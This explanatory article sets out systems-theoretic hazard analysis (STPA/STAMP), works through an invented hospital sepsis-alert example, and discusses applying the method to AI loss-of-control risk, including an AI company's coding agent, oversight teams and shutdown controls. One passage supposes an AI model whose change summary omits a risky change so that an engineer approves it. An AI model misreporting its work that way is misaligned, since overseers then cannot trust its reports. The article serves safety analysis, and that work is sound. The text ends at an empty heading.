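# Systems-theoretic hazard analysis for AI systems and how to shorten its hazard lists

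## Safety as a problem of control

Hazard analysis identifies how a system could do harm before it does any, so that people can change its design or operation. Engineers have traditionally done this by looking for parts that might break. Systems-theoretic hazard analysis instead treats an accident as a failure by the people and devices controlling a system to keep it within safe limits. A broken part is only one possible cause of that failure. The main method of this kind is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), introduced for complex systems in which software and people share control. In the last few years, researchers have begun to use it on AI systems.

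### Losses, hazards and constraints

The vocabulary is small, and several of the words have narrower meanings than in everyday speech. A *loss* is an outcome that people with a stake in the system regard as unacceptable. Besides death and injury, Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook of STPA, count a failed mission, a leak of sensitive information or damage to a reputation as losses.

A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. Leveson and Thomas explain the difference between a hazard and a loss with a nuclear power plant. Whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends partly on the wind and on how close the nearest town is. The plant's engineers can't control the wind and may have no say over the town, but they can control whether the material gets out. The release is therefore the hazard and the deaths are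 the loss. Keeping the two apart helps an analyst focus on what the engineers can change. Under this definition, brake failure, which most people would call a hazard, is a possible cause of one.

A *safety constraint* is a condition that the system must satisfy. The analyst usually derives it by inverting a hazard, so the hazard "aircraft come too close to each other in flight" becomes the constraint "aircraft must keep a minimum distance from each other".

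### Accidents in which every part works

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers ask how each component could fail and trace the consequences. In fault tree analysis, they start with an accident and work back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. A team doing a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a common method in chemical plants, goes through the process looking for deviations from the intended conditions, such as no flow in a pipe that should have some.

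All of this depends on taking the system apart or breaking its behaviour into a chain of events. Leveson and Thomas point out that this works when each part behaves the same on its own as it does in the whole, and when the parts don't influence one another through feedback. Putting a probability on a failure also requires assuming that failures occur at random. These assumptions were true or close enough for older electromechanical machinery, but they fit software badly. Software doesn't wear out, and when it contributes to an accident, it has typically done what its developers intended in a situation where that was the wrong thing to do. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson criticizes fault trees that contain a box labelled "Software Fails", because the label doesn't identify anything an engineer could fix.

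The same paper describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England that illustrates what such a tree leaves out. Leveson took the example from a 1982 account by the chemical-safety writer Trevor Kletz. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water into a condenser, which carried off the heat of the reaction. The programmers had instructions to make the computer leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant. The computer did this when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. But the catalyst had just entered the reactor, and the computer had only started to increase the cooling water, so the water stayed at a low rate. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

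Every component in the plant did its job. The computer followed its requirements, and the relief valve opened as it should. Better components would have given the same result. The plant lacked a rule that cooling water must be running whenever catalyst enters the reactor. The programmers would have needed one more requirement, to always open the water valve before the catalyst valve. The sociologist Charles Perrow called accidents that arise from the way parts interact "system accidents", and Leveson argues that most software-related accidents are of this type.

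The older methods may also find such cases. A HAZOP team at the English plant might well have asked what happens when there is too little cooling water, since that is a deviation that can occur without anything breaking. The team would then have had to connect the low flow with the emergency instruction, which looks harmless on paper, and with the few moments after the catalyst goes in. Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), calls HAZOP "a very powerful hazard analysis method" and concedes that very few scientific comparisons between it and STPA exist. She mostly objects to the traditional tools' assumptions, because most of the tools are 50 to 70 years old and engineers have since changed what they build.

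### The STAMP model

Leveson responded in 2004 with a new model of how accidents happen, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). It is a set of assumptions and doesn't include a procedure for analysis. Its central assumption is that safety is a property of the whole system. An engineer can test how reliably a valve opens on its own, but nobody can tell whether the valve is safe without knowing what it is connected to. A plant can therefore be dangerous even if all its parts are reliable.

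If safety depends on how the parts interact, then someone or something must control those interactions by keeping them within limits. A *controller* is a person, team, program or AI model that directs a process. *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024), from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, gives a thermostat as a rudimentary example. Each time the thermostat switches the heating on or off, it takes a *control action*, a command or decision that changes the process. The temperature reading it receives is *feedback*. A controller uses feedback to update its *process model*, which is its representation of the state of the process, and chooses control actions based on that model. A thermostat's process model is a single number, while an air traffic controller's must include where many aircraft are and where they are heading.

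The process model matters because a controller can act sensibly on a false belief. Leveson mentions accidents, including Three Mile Island, in which operators commanded a valve to move and the display showed that it had moved when it had not. The designers had wired the indicator to register electrical power at the valve, and the valve did have power. An investigator who writes "operator error" in such a case has stopped too early, since anyone looking at that display would have done the same.

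In STAMP, an accident happens when the controls do not enforce the safety constraints. A constraint may be missing, as at the English reactor, or it may exist but not be enforced, or the controller may have an inaccurate model of the process. STAMP still includes component failures, as one kind of disturbance that the controls should handle.

Controllers also have controllers. A program runs the valves, an operator supervises the program, managers write the operator's procedures and decide how much training she gets, and a regulator inspects the company. At each level, commands go down and feedback comes up. Analysts draw these relationships in a diagram called the *control structure*. Leveson's general version goes up as far as the legislature. She built on the work of the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who with Inge Svedung had described risk management as a hierarchy from government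 down to staff. Their model still used chains of events within each level and concentrated on operations. Leveson extended the idea of control to the machinery and added a second hierarchy for the people who develop the system.

The 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, shows why the upper levels matter. In Leveson's reconstruction, operators were warming up a reactor with ethylbenzene after maintenance. Tests had once shown that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst, and everyone still believed it, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The operators had written their own start-up instructions without the experience to do it, and no safety engineer had reviewed them. The regulators, short of resources, mainly checked that the company had the right procedures on file. An analyst who looked only at the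 reactor would have found design flaws, such as too few temperature sensors, but not the reasons nobody had caught them.

Leveson objects to event chains partly because the investigator decides where the chain begins, so the "root cause" depends on where he stopped asking. STAMP also involves an arbitrary choice, because the analyst decides where to draw the system's boundary. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a system is an abstraction conceived by the analyst, and they advise drawing the boundary around the parts over which the designers have some control. That is sensible advice, but because operators, managers and regulators can all count as controllers, two competent teams could draw quite different boundaries around the same machine.

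### The methods built on it, and one from elsewhere

Analysts use STPA before an accident. In four steps, they identify losses and hazards, model the control structure, find the commands that could cause harm, and work out why a controller might give them. Investigators use Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) after an accident to find out why the existing controls did not prevent it. In *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development*, Fleming (2015) proposed Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) for the earliest stage of a project, when there is only a document describing how the future system should operate. Fleming tried it on a concept from the United States Federal Aviation Administration.

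The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is often discussed alongside these methods, but it comes from a separate tradition, resilience engineering. Its author, the psychologist Erik Hollnagel, holds that failures and successes have the same source. *Introduction to FRAM* explains that FRAM's users therefore describe how everyday work varies and how several ordinary variations can reinforce one another. This helps in an area where STPA is weak. ICAO lists as one of STPA's limitations that analysts may struggle to model precisely how front-line workers adapt to conditions as they arise.

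STPA is almost as old as STAMP. In *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, Leveson (2004) described an early version called "STAMP-based Analysis" and applied it to an aircraft collision-avoidance system and to Ontario's public water supply. The water supply example was largely about management and government regulation, so the method covered organisations from the start.

### Where engineers use it

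Leveson reports that STPA is now widely used in aviation, defence and the automotive industry, but less so in the process industry, where HAZOP remains common. She is not a neutral source, and independent figures are hard to find. ICAO says that a growing number of well-established aerospace firms have tried or adopted STAMP but generally do not discuss it publicly. ICAO recommends STPA as a complement to existing safety management in guidance that its Safety Management Panel wrote for people who manage aviation risk, which is at least a sign of official acceptance. The guidance also warns that the effort may be too much for very small organisations to take on alone.

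SAE International, a standards body with roots in the car industry, published *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices* (J3187) for automotive systems in 2022. A revision in May 2023 extended it to safety-critical systems in any industry. On 25 March 2025, SAE published *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (J3307), a 42-page document that sets out the terms and steps of an analysis and the written results it must produce. Mark Vernacchia, a former General Motors engineer who chairs the SAE task force on STPA, presented it at an MIT workshop the next day. In *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025), Vernacchia says that J3307 covers the "what" of STPA and J3187 the "how", and that practitioners from more than 47 companies worked on the standard over five years.

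A company can use J3307 to meet a contract or a regulation that calls for a safety assessment. Its intended users include healthcare researchers and the engineers who keep Google Maps running, for whom the controlled process is a virtual map. The method applies even when nothing physical moves, which helps to explain why people who work on AI took an interest in it.

### Why apply it to AI

Suppose an AI model writes changes to a company's software and an engineer approves or rejects them. The model controls the software, and the engineer controls the model, using test results and whatever summary the model supplies as feedback. If the summary omits a risky change, she may approve it in good faith, like the operators with the misleading valve display. The manager who decides how many changes she must review in an hour is also a controller, and a team that tests only the model will learn nothing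 about the manager's role.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) gives this double role as one reason for choosing STPA. Another is that traditional hazard analysis has worked best on systems whose behaviour is mostly deterministic and whose objectives are explicitly programmed, whereas AI models learn and can acquire new abilities. Like the computer at the English reactor, an AI model can also behave exactly as its developers trained it to and still contribute to a loss. One constraint in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) is that safeguards and oversight must match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. A developer could not satisfy this by changing the model alone, because the constraint also applies to whoever measures the capabilities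 and whoever sets the level of oversight.

Leveson argued in 2004 that software that gives an operator information controls the process indirectly, and that errors in it can lead to accidents. She was rejecting the defence that such software only advises and a human takes the decision, which is also a common defence of AI tools. By 2026, she expected AI in process control to worsen the difficulties operators already have in supervising automation.

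It is still uncertain how well the method carries over to AI. Barrett and colleagues worked with one simple type of control loop and did not fully address systems of several AI agents or systems that modify their own training. They call it an open question whether their framework would hold for AI at or beyond human level, and acknowledge that no evidence on this can exist yet. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, raises a more basic doubt. AI systems often get their specification from examples rather than written procedures, and the method may need changes to handle this. The programmers at the reactor could have added a line of code to open the water valve first, but a trained model's behaviour isn't written line by line, so a team that has found the right constraint may have to enforce it from outside, through permissions, filters and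 human reviewers. Each of these then has to be analysed too.

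## From a hazard to constraints and controls

STPA has four steps, and each builds on the results of the last. The example here is an invented hospital where an AI model reads patients' electronic records and warns staff when someone may have sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Sepsis can kill quickly, and patients do better when antibiotics start early. But its first signs, such as a fast pulse and rapid breathing, also occur in many milder illnesses.

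In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to a model under development in the Netherlands that predicts sepsis in pre-term infants before a clinician suspects it. This was one of three case studies behind PHASE, their adaptation of STPA for AI.

The invented model gives every patient a risk score every five minutes. If the score passes a threshold, the model raises an on-screen alert for the patient's physician, who can order treatment or dismiss the alert. Dismissing it stops the model from raising alerts for that patient for six hours. A safety committee sets the threshold and can suspend the model. The five control actions are therefore raising an alert, ordering treatment, dismissing an alert, setting the threshold and suspending the model. The times and numbers are illustrative and are not clinical guidance.

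### Step 1: losses, hazards and constraints

Leveson and Thomas suggest starting with the system's stakeholders, asking what they value, and turning each answer into a loss. Patients want to recover, so the first loss is L-1: a patient dies or suffers lasting injury. Doctors want antibiotics that will still work next year, which gives L-2: bacteria in the hospital become resistant to its antibiotics. Neither loss mentions the model, because a loss such as "the model misses a case" would include an assumption about the cause. The team would then start by examining the model when it should be asking who else could have saved the patient.

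Sepsis itself doesn't qualify as a hazard, since the hospital can't always stop a patient from developing it. The staff can control how long a patient waits for treatment, and how long someone stays on drugs that she doesn't need:

- H-1: A patient with sepsis goes without treatment for more than an hour after the first signs. [L-1]
- H-2: A patient without sepsis stays on treatment for it for more than two days. [L-1, L-2]

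The brackets record which losses each hazard can lead to. H-2 lists L-1 because antibiotics have side effects. It also has a time limit because doctors have to start antibiotics before the test results come back, so even on a well-run ward some patients without sepsis will receive them. A hazard should be a state that nobody ever wants the system to be in. As a counterexample, Leveson and Thomas give an aircraft in flight, which could arguably lead to a loss but which an airline can't reasonably try to prevent.

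The team then turns each hazard into constraints. H-1 gives three:

- SC-1a: A patient with sepsis must receive treatment within an hour of the first signs.
- SC-1b: If a patient with sepsis has waited longer than an hour, staff must find out and start treatment immediately.
- SC-1c: If the delay has harmed a patient, the hospital must treat the harm, look for other patients in the same position, and correct the cause.

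SC-1a forbids the hazardous state, SC-1b requires staff to detect it and get out of it, and SC-1c covers recovery after a loss. Leveson and Thomas describe constraints like SC-1a and SC-1b. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, which applied STPA to an AI company's internal use of a coding agent, informally added the recovery constraint. In that analysis, the first constraint requires safeguards to match the deployed model's abilities. The second requires the company to notice any mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. If a mismatch leads to a loss, the third requires the company to halt the model, audit what it did during the mismatch, repair the harm, and keep the model switched off until someone has validated the safeguards.

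Writing all three can change the design. In the hospital, SC-1b requires someone to know which septic patients have been waiting too long. The model can't be the only source of that information, since a patient may be waiting because the model missed her. A team that wrote only SC-1a might not notice that the hospital needs a second way to find these patients.

H-2 leads to constraints in the same way. Treatment must stop within two days if the patient doesn't have sepsis. If it has gone on longer, staff must notice and stop it. If it has caused harm, they must treat the side effects or contain the resistant bacteria.

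None of these constraints specifies a solution. Leveson and Thomas make this a rule. In their example, the constraint is that someone or something must detect when two aircraft get too close and prevent a collision, and the choice of a collision avoidance system comes later. If SC-1a had said that the model must page the physician, the team might never have considered asking a nurse to check every patient at fixed times.

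### Step 2: the control structure

In a diagram of this system, the safety committee is at the top, the physician and the model are side by side below it, and the patient's care is at the bottom. Two arrows run down from the committee to the model, one for setting its threshold and one for suspending it. The alert goes from the model to the physician, and the dismissal goes back. An arrow for ordering treatment runs down from the physician to the patient's care, which includes the nurses who carry out the orders.

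Feedback travels upwards. Nurses enter pulse, blood pressure and other readings in the record, and the laboratory adds its results. The model reads only the record, whereas the physician can also examine the patient and talk to the nurses. The committee gets a monthly report of how many alerts the model raised and what share the physicians dismissed.

To check whether this feedback is enough, Leveson and Thomas start from each controller's responsibilities, then ask what information it needs to fulfil them and where that information comes from. In their main example, an aircraft's automatic brake controller is responsible for pulsing the brakes in a skid, so it needs to detect skids, which it can do from measurements of wheel speed. The hospital's committee is responsible for a threshold that catches septic patients in time, so its process model must include how many of them the sepsis model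 misses. The monthly report can't supply that number because it counts alerts, and missed patients don't produce any. The hospital needs someone to compare the alerts with the patients whom doctors later diagnosed with sepsis. Leveson and Thomas note that just drawing the diagram can expose flaws like this one before the team considers any unsafe actions.

The process models of the physician and the AI model deserve the same attention. The physician judges whether the patient has sepsis, but she also has a view of how often the alerts are right, which affects how quickly she responds to the next one. She may not know that dismissing an alert silences the model for six hours. If she dismisses one at noon and hears nothing more by five, she may take the silence as a sign that the patient is doing well.

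The alert is hard to classify as a control action or as feedback. Leveson and Thomas associate control with authority and with supervising something to achieve a goal, and the model has no authority over the physician, so a team could reasonably draw the alert as feedback. It counts as a control action here because its purpose is to bring the physician to the bedside. A mistake of this kind usually makes little difference. If the team draws the alert as feedback, it will not examine a missing alert in step 3, but it will find the same problem in step 4, when it considers missing or late feedback. The arrow shows only that the design includes a way of sending the alert, and the physician may still ignore it.

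### Step 3: unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context. The context is essential, because if an action were dangerous in every situation, nobody would have put it in the design. Leveson and Thomas list four ways in which an action can be unsafe. A controller may fail to give it when the situation requires it, or give it when it should not. It may also give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or let it last too long or stop too soon. The team tests each control action against all four:

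| Control action | Not giving it is unsafe when... | Giving it is unsafe when... | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model raises an alert | a patient has signs of sepsis and nobody has started treatment [H-1] | the patient has no sepsis and the physician already has more alerts than she can read [H-1] | the alert comes too late for treatment to start within the hour [H-1] | does not apply: an alert is a single message |
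| Physician orders treatment | the patient has sepsis [H-1] | tests have already ruled sepsis out [H-2] | the first dose comes before a nurse has drawn blood for testing [H-2] | treatment stops before the infection has cleared [H-1] or goes on after tests have ruled sepsis out [H-2] |
| Physician dismisses an alert | the alert is false and hides others further down her list [H-1] | the patient has sepsis and is not on treatment [H-1] | she dismisses it before the laboratory results arrive [H-1] | the six-hour silence continues after the patient gets worse [H-1] |
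| Committee sets the threshold | the hospital's patients have changed and the old threshold no longer suits them [H-1] | the new threshold is too high for septic patients to reach in time, or so low that false alerts swamp the physicians [H-1] | the change comes weeks after a new version of the model goes live [H-1] | does not apply: the threshold stays until the committee changes it |
| Committee suspends the model | the model is missing septic patients and staff rely on it [H-1] | the wards have no other way of checking for sepsis [H-1] | the suspension starts before the wards have resumed manual checks [H-1] | the suspension ends before anyone has tested the repair, or long after [H-1] |

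If the first dose of antibiotics comes before the nurse has drawn blood, it can kill the bacteria in the sample before the laboratory finds them. The test may then never show whether the patient was infected, and she may stay on the drugs for longer than she needs. The threshold can be too high or too low, which is why Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to consider both whenever an action includes a setting. Duration applies to a dismissal in this hospital's design, since the click starts six hours of silence. A hurried team might still write "does not apply" because a dismissal is a single click. Leveson and Thomas advise going back over every cell marked as not applicable.

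Other cells are empty because the case they describe creates no hazard. In *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, Baumgart and Punnekkat analysed a quarry where driverless vehicles carry crushed rock and a remote operator can ask the fleet's software for control of one of them. A late request would at worst frustrate the operator, so they recorded nothing. If the operator's equipment sends a request by accident, a vehicle may leave the fleet's control without the operator's knowledge and move towards people, so they recorded that case.

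Two entries from the hospital's table, written out in full, look like this:

- UCA-1: The model does not raise an alert when a patient has signs of sepsis and nobody has started treatment. [H-1]
- UCA-2: The physician dismisses an alert while the patient has sepsis and is not receiving treatment. [H-1]

Leveson and Thomas require an unsafe control action (UCA) to have five parts. In UCA-2, the controller is the physician, the type is "given", and the action is the dismissal. The context is that the patient has sepsis and is not receiving treatment, and the link is to hazard H-1. In UCA-1, the controller is the model and the type is "not given".

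The context must describe the patient's actual condition. "The physician dismisses an alert because she wrongly thinks the patient is stable" is a mistake at this stage because it names one cause, which discourages the team from looking for others. "The physician dismisses an alert and the patient dies" gives the outcome but not the circumstances in which the dismissal is wrong, so the team couldn't turn it into a rule for physicians.

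Nurses also watch for sepsis, but Leveson and Thomas do not accept this as a reason to treat UCA-1 as harmless and leave it out. STPA is a worst-case method, and the nurses may be busy or may have come to rely on the model. The hospital also wouldn't want a model that overlooks septic patients, however good its nurses are.

Sometimes an unsafe action matches none of the hazards on the list. Suppose the physician orders an antibiotic that the patient is allergic to. The order is dangerous, but the patient has sepsis and is being treated for it, so neither H-1 nor H-2 applies. Leveson and Thomas treat this as a sign that a hazard may be missing, so the team would return to step 1 and consider adding it.

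They also claim that the four types are "provably complete". This is easy to accept, because an action either happens or doesn't, and if it happens it has a time and perhaps a duration. But a complete set of types doesn't ensure that a team will think of every context. For example, the table has a column for giving treatment when it's dangerous, but the team will list the allergy there only if someone knows about allergies.

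Baumgart and Punnekkat argue that because STPA deals with one control action at a time, it cannot find dangerous combinations of actions, or cases in which connected systems have conflicting information about the current state. The hospital could easily create such a combination. Suppose the committee raises the threshold slightly in the same week as the software team lengthens the silence after a dismissal from six hours to eight. Each change might look harmless on its own, but together they could leave a patient who is getting worse without an alert for most of a day.

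"Cannot" seems too strong, because Leveson and Thomas allow the context to include previous actions, and in step 4 they tell analysts to look for conflicting commands from different controllers. But nothing in the table prompts a team to consider pairs of actions, so the team has to think of them without help. Baumgart and Punnekkat propose adding a formal model of each system's possible states. They have used Petri nets, a type of diagram that shows states and the transitions between them, to find inconsistencies.

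At the end of the step, the team turns each unsafe control action into a constraint on its controller. UCA-1 becomes "the model must raise an alert within TBD minutes when a patient's record shows signs of sepsis and nobody has started treatment". TBD stands for "to be determined", and Leveson and Thomas use it wherever someone still has to supply a number.

### Step 4: loss scenarios

Next, the team asks why UCA-1 might happen. A loss scenario explains what could cause an unsafe control action, or what could keep a correct action from taking effect. The most common mistake is to list factors, such as "network fault" or "late data", without connecting them to a situation. According to Leveson and Thomas, such a list makes it easy to miss how factors combine, and reduces the analysis to a search for single failures.

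The search for scenarios used to be the least structured part of the method, and some practitioners found it ad hoc compared with the table in step 3. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2024) developed a more formal procedure for them, which divides scenarios into four classes according to where in the control loop things go wrong. For an action that a controller fails to give, such as the alert in UCA-1, the classes are as follows.

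In the first class, the controller receives correct feedback and still makes the wrong decision. For example, a patient's record shows low blood pressure and fast breathing, and nobody has started treatment. Most septic patients in the model's training data also had a fast pulse. This patient takes a beta blocker, a heart drug that keeps the pulse slow, so her score stays just below the threshold and the model raises no alert.

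In the second, the feedback is wrong, missing or late, which leads to the decision. A nurse measures another patient's blood pressure at two o'clock and writes it on paper. The ward is busy, so she doesn't enter it in the record until five. For three hours the record shows him as stable, and the model scores him on that basis.

The third class covers correct actions that never reach the process. For example, the model raises the alert in time, but the hospital's software sends it to the physician named in the patient's record, whose shift has ended, so nobody on duty sees it.

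Finally, the process may receive the action but not respond to it. For example, the physician on duty reads the alert, but she is resuscitating someone else, and two hours pass before anyone examines the patient.

A more accurate model would help the patient on the beta blocker but not the other three, who would be waiting for treatment even if the model never made a mistake with the data it had.

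In the last two scenarios, the model raises the alert, so UCA-1 does not occur. They still belong under UCA-1 because the result for the patient is the same. Thomas reverses the pattern for an action that is dangerous when given, such as the dismissal in UCA-2. In one scenario, the physician does not dismiss the alert, but the model receives a dismissal anyway, perhaps because the software clears her list at the end of her shift. In another, the model receives no dismissal but goes silent after a restart.

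Each class specifies two facts, and the team has to explain how both can be true at once. Thomas demonstrates this with the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed because its computer shut down the descent engines about 40 metres above the surface. The unsafe control action is the computer's command to disable the engines while the lander is in the air. For the class with bad feedback, the two facts are that the lander is in the air and that the touchdown signal indicates it has landed.

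Thomas tells the analyst to consider a broken sensor, which is the easy explanation, but also to suppose that the sensor is working and ask what it must be detecting. These sensors reacted to vibration in the lander's feet, so a working sensor that reports a landing must be detecting vibration. The analyst can then ask the engineers specifically what could shake the feet while the lander is still descending. They might mention the parachute or the unfolding of the legs. On the real mission, the unfolding of the legs caused the vibration.

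In the hospital example, the same reasoning leads to the nurse's piece of paper. If the patient is getting worse but the record lists him as stable, and every instrument works, then either someone measured the change without recording it or nobody has measured it yet.

The people who answer these questions do not need to know anything about STPA. Thomas reports that in one real project, the system's experts gave useful causes for a scenario in under 15 minutes. He says that in every application so far, the procedure has found critical scenarios that earlier work had overlooked, though he is assessing his own method. He concedes that the extra rules take longer to teach, and he isn't sure whether the analysis itself takes longer.

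### From "alerts must be timely" to a control

A constraint describes what must be true, and a control is what a person or machine does to make it true. Suppose the hospital already has a written policy that sepsis alerts must be timely. This policy would not help the patient whose alert went to a physician who had gone home. It sets no time limit, so nobody could tell whether the hospital had broken it. It also doesn't make anyone responsible or require anyone to measure how long alerts take.

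The time limit can come from SC-1a, which allows an hour from the first signs to treatment. The team has to divide this hour among the steps, so "timely" means something different for each one. It might allow 15 minutes for the signs to reach the record, 5 for the model to calculate its next score, 15 for a doctor to acknowledge the alert, and 25 for the doctor to examine the patient, order antibiotics and have a nurse give the first dose.

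The sum can show that a constraint is impossible to meet. On a ward where nurses take readings every four hours, the signs could go unrecorded for several times the hour that SC-1a allows. No improvement to the model would make up for that. The hospital would have to take readings more often, use equipment that takes them continuously, or admit that it can't meet SC-1a on that ward.

"A doctor must acknowledge every alert within 15 minutes" is still only a requirement, and it doesn't get the alert to a doctor who is on duty. Thomas recommends looking for solutions twice, once when the team knows only the general form of the scenario and again when it knows the detailed cause. Here, the general form is that the model raises an alert and no doctor on duty receives it. Knowing only this, the team could already have the system require an acknowledgement and pass the alert to someone else if none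 arrives. Once the team learns that the software sends alerts to a named physician, it could have the software send them to whoever is on duty for that ward.

Both changes are sensible. Sending alerts to the doctor on duty removes the cause that the team found. Passing on unacknowledged alerts also covers causes the team missed, such as a dead pager battery or a doctor who has swapped shifts without telling anyone. But it doesn't correct any of these causes, and it uses up some of the 15 minutes each time. If the hospital could make only one of these changes, passing on unacknowledged alerts would probably protect more patients.

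Suppose the hospital chooses that option. If no one acknowledges an alert within 5 minutes, the software sends it to the duty doctor for the ward. If no one acknowledges it after another 5 minutes, the software calls the nurse in charge, who has the remaining 5 minutes to find a doctor in person. The hospital makes its head of clinical systems the owner of the rule, with responsibility for keeping it working and authority to change it.

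She also has to test the control. Once a month, at a change of shift, her staff create a record for a fictitious patient whose listed physician has just gone off duty, and enter readings that should trigger an alert. The control passes if a doctor on duty acknowledges the alert within 15 minutes. They test at a change of shift, even though a quiet afternoon would be easier, because that is when the situation in the scenario arises.

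She needs feedback between tests, so every week the software sends her figures on how long each alert waited for an acknowledgement and how many alerts reached the nurse in charge. If more than one alert in twenty reaches the nurse in charge, she checks the duty list. These figures can show that the control is getting worse before a patient is harmed. Leveson and Thomas say a team can develop such leading indicators of risk from an STPA.

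The new control adds a control action, passing on an alert, so the team has to go back to step 3 and ask when that action would be unsafe. The physician might already be at the bedside and too busy to press the button. The software would then call a second doctor away from another patient who needs her. The hospital could let nurses acknowledge an alert on the physician's behalf, but it would have to make sure they did so only when the physician was at the bedside.

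### Keeping the links

At this stage, the hospital has a software rule with an owner, a test and a weekly report. A new manager who came across the rule in a list of settings would have no idea why it was there. Traceability means recording the links from each scenario back through the unsafe control action and the hazard to a loss. With the control added at the end, the record might look like this:

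| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Loss (L-1) | A patient dies or suffers lasting injury. |
| Hazard (H-1) | A patient with sepsis goes without treatment for more than an hour after the first signs. |
| Constraint (SC-1a) | A patient with sepsis must receive treatment within an hour of the first signs. |
| Unsafe control action (UCA-1) | The model does not raise an alert when a patient has signs of sepsis and nobody has started treatment. |
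| Scenario | The model raises the alert, but the software sends it to a physician who has gone off duty. |
| Requirement | A doctor on duty must acknowledge every alert within 15 minutes. |
| Control | The software passes unacknowledged alerts to the duty doctor after 5 minutes and to the nurse in charge after 10. |
| Owner | Head of clinical systems |
| Test | Monthly alert for a fictitious patient at a change of shift |
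| Feedback | Weekly waiting times, and the share of alerts that reach the nurse in charge |

The brackets in the earlier steps record most of these links. Leveson and Thomas trace each hazard to losses, each constraint and unsafe control action to hazards, and each scenario to the unsafe control action it explains. The hospital has to add the owner. For Rismani and colleagues, one of the main benefits of using STPA on AI systems is that it produces chains connecting a harm to the people who can reduce it. Such a chain is only useful if it ends with somebody who can act. If the hospital had named the safety committee as the owner, the weekly figures would have gone to people who meet once a month and can't change the software.

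Staff can follow the record in either direction. If the nurses ask to end the extra calls, the manager can trace the rule back to H-1, see that it protects patients whose alerts would otherwise go unseen, and look for another way to protect them before she switches it off. An auditor can start from a hazard and check whether each scenario under it has a control. In this hospital, he would find that the nurse's late readings still have none.

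The team can also use the links to find which scenarios to review when the hospital changes something. If the hospital installs a version of the model that reads the nurses' written notes as well as their measurements, the scenarios that depend on what the model reads need another look. These include the patient on the beta blocker and the late blood pressure reading, because the notes might describe symptoms that don't show up in the measurements, or might arrive even later. The scenario where the alert went to an off-duty physician doesn't depend on the model's data, so its analysis can stay as it is.

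## Why the lists grow so long

The hospital's record follows one scenario from a loss to a control. The same small system, with three controllers and five control actions, could easily produce more than two hundred others. Much of this growth comes from STPA itself and would happen even without AI.

### Multiplication

Each of the five control actions can be unsafe in four ways, so the table in step 3 has 20 cells. If each cell holds one unsafe control action, taking them all through Thomas's four classes of scenario makes 80 questions. If the team finds three causes for each question, it has 240 scenarios. The three is a guess, but the other numbers come from the method. In the hospital's table, two cells don't apply and three hold two unsafe control actions each, so there are 21 in total, which would lead to 252 scenarios.

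Other descriptions of STPA have the same structure. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), the analyst considers every unsafe control action under four subtypes of scenario. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) is a German study of what triggers hazards in automated vehicles that are working as designed. It examines only one hazard but still attributes the large number of scenarios to the way STPA separates types of cause.

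Under the hospital's assumptions, each control action accounts for 48 scenarios. The hospital fixed one scenario with a rule for passing on unacknowledged alerts. That rule added a control action, so it may have added 48 more scenarios. Most of them will probably be minor, but the team can't know that until it has considered them.

The list can also grow as analysts distinguish more contexts for each control action. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), a study for the United States road-safety regulator, uses a set of variables to describe these contexts. Suppose the hospital's team did this for dismissing an alert, using three yes-or-no facts: whether the patient has sepsis, whether treatment has started, and whether the physician has other alerts waiting. These facts give eight possible situations, and checking each against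 the four types of unsafe action takes 32 questions instead of the original table's four.

### 250 scenarios for a coding agent

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* suggests that the arithmetic is realistic. The paper models a generic AI company whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. The model is based on published safety frameworks, risk reports and other public documents, and was kept simple. It has three controllers (a software engineer, a safety and security oversight team, and the agent), with the company's codebase as the controlled process at the bottom.

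The controllers have seven control actions between them. The engineer can give the agent commands in a chat, change its permissions or shut down a running copy of it. The oversight team can also shut down a copy, or replace its output with a response from a more trusted model. The agent can write code and run commands on a computer.

Seven actions and four types make 28 cells. The researchers left nine blank and put two entries in each of three others, which gives 22 unsafe control actions. They then had a large language model write scenarios for each one in all four classes. After independent verification, there were about 250 scenarios, or roughly 11 for each unsafe control action and just under three per class. This is almost exactly what the hospital example assumes.

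The researchers found these scenarios "far too granular" for such a simple control structure and hard to characterise, and they later merged them into a much shorter list. The language model may partly explain why there were so many. A person writing out every scenario stops when the next one no longer seems worth the effort, but a language model can produce another dozen with almost no extra effort from the analyst. The total may therefore depend on the instructions to the model as much as on the system. A large total also doesn't mean the list is complete. The researchers warn that using a language model can skew which scenarios an analyst considers and doesn't guarantee full coverage.

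### Additions without removals

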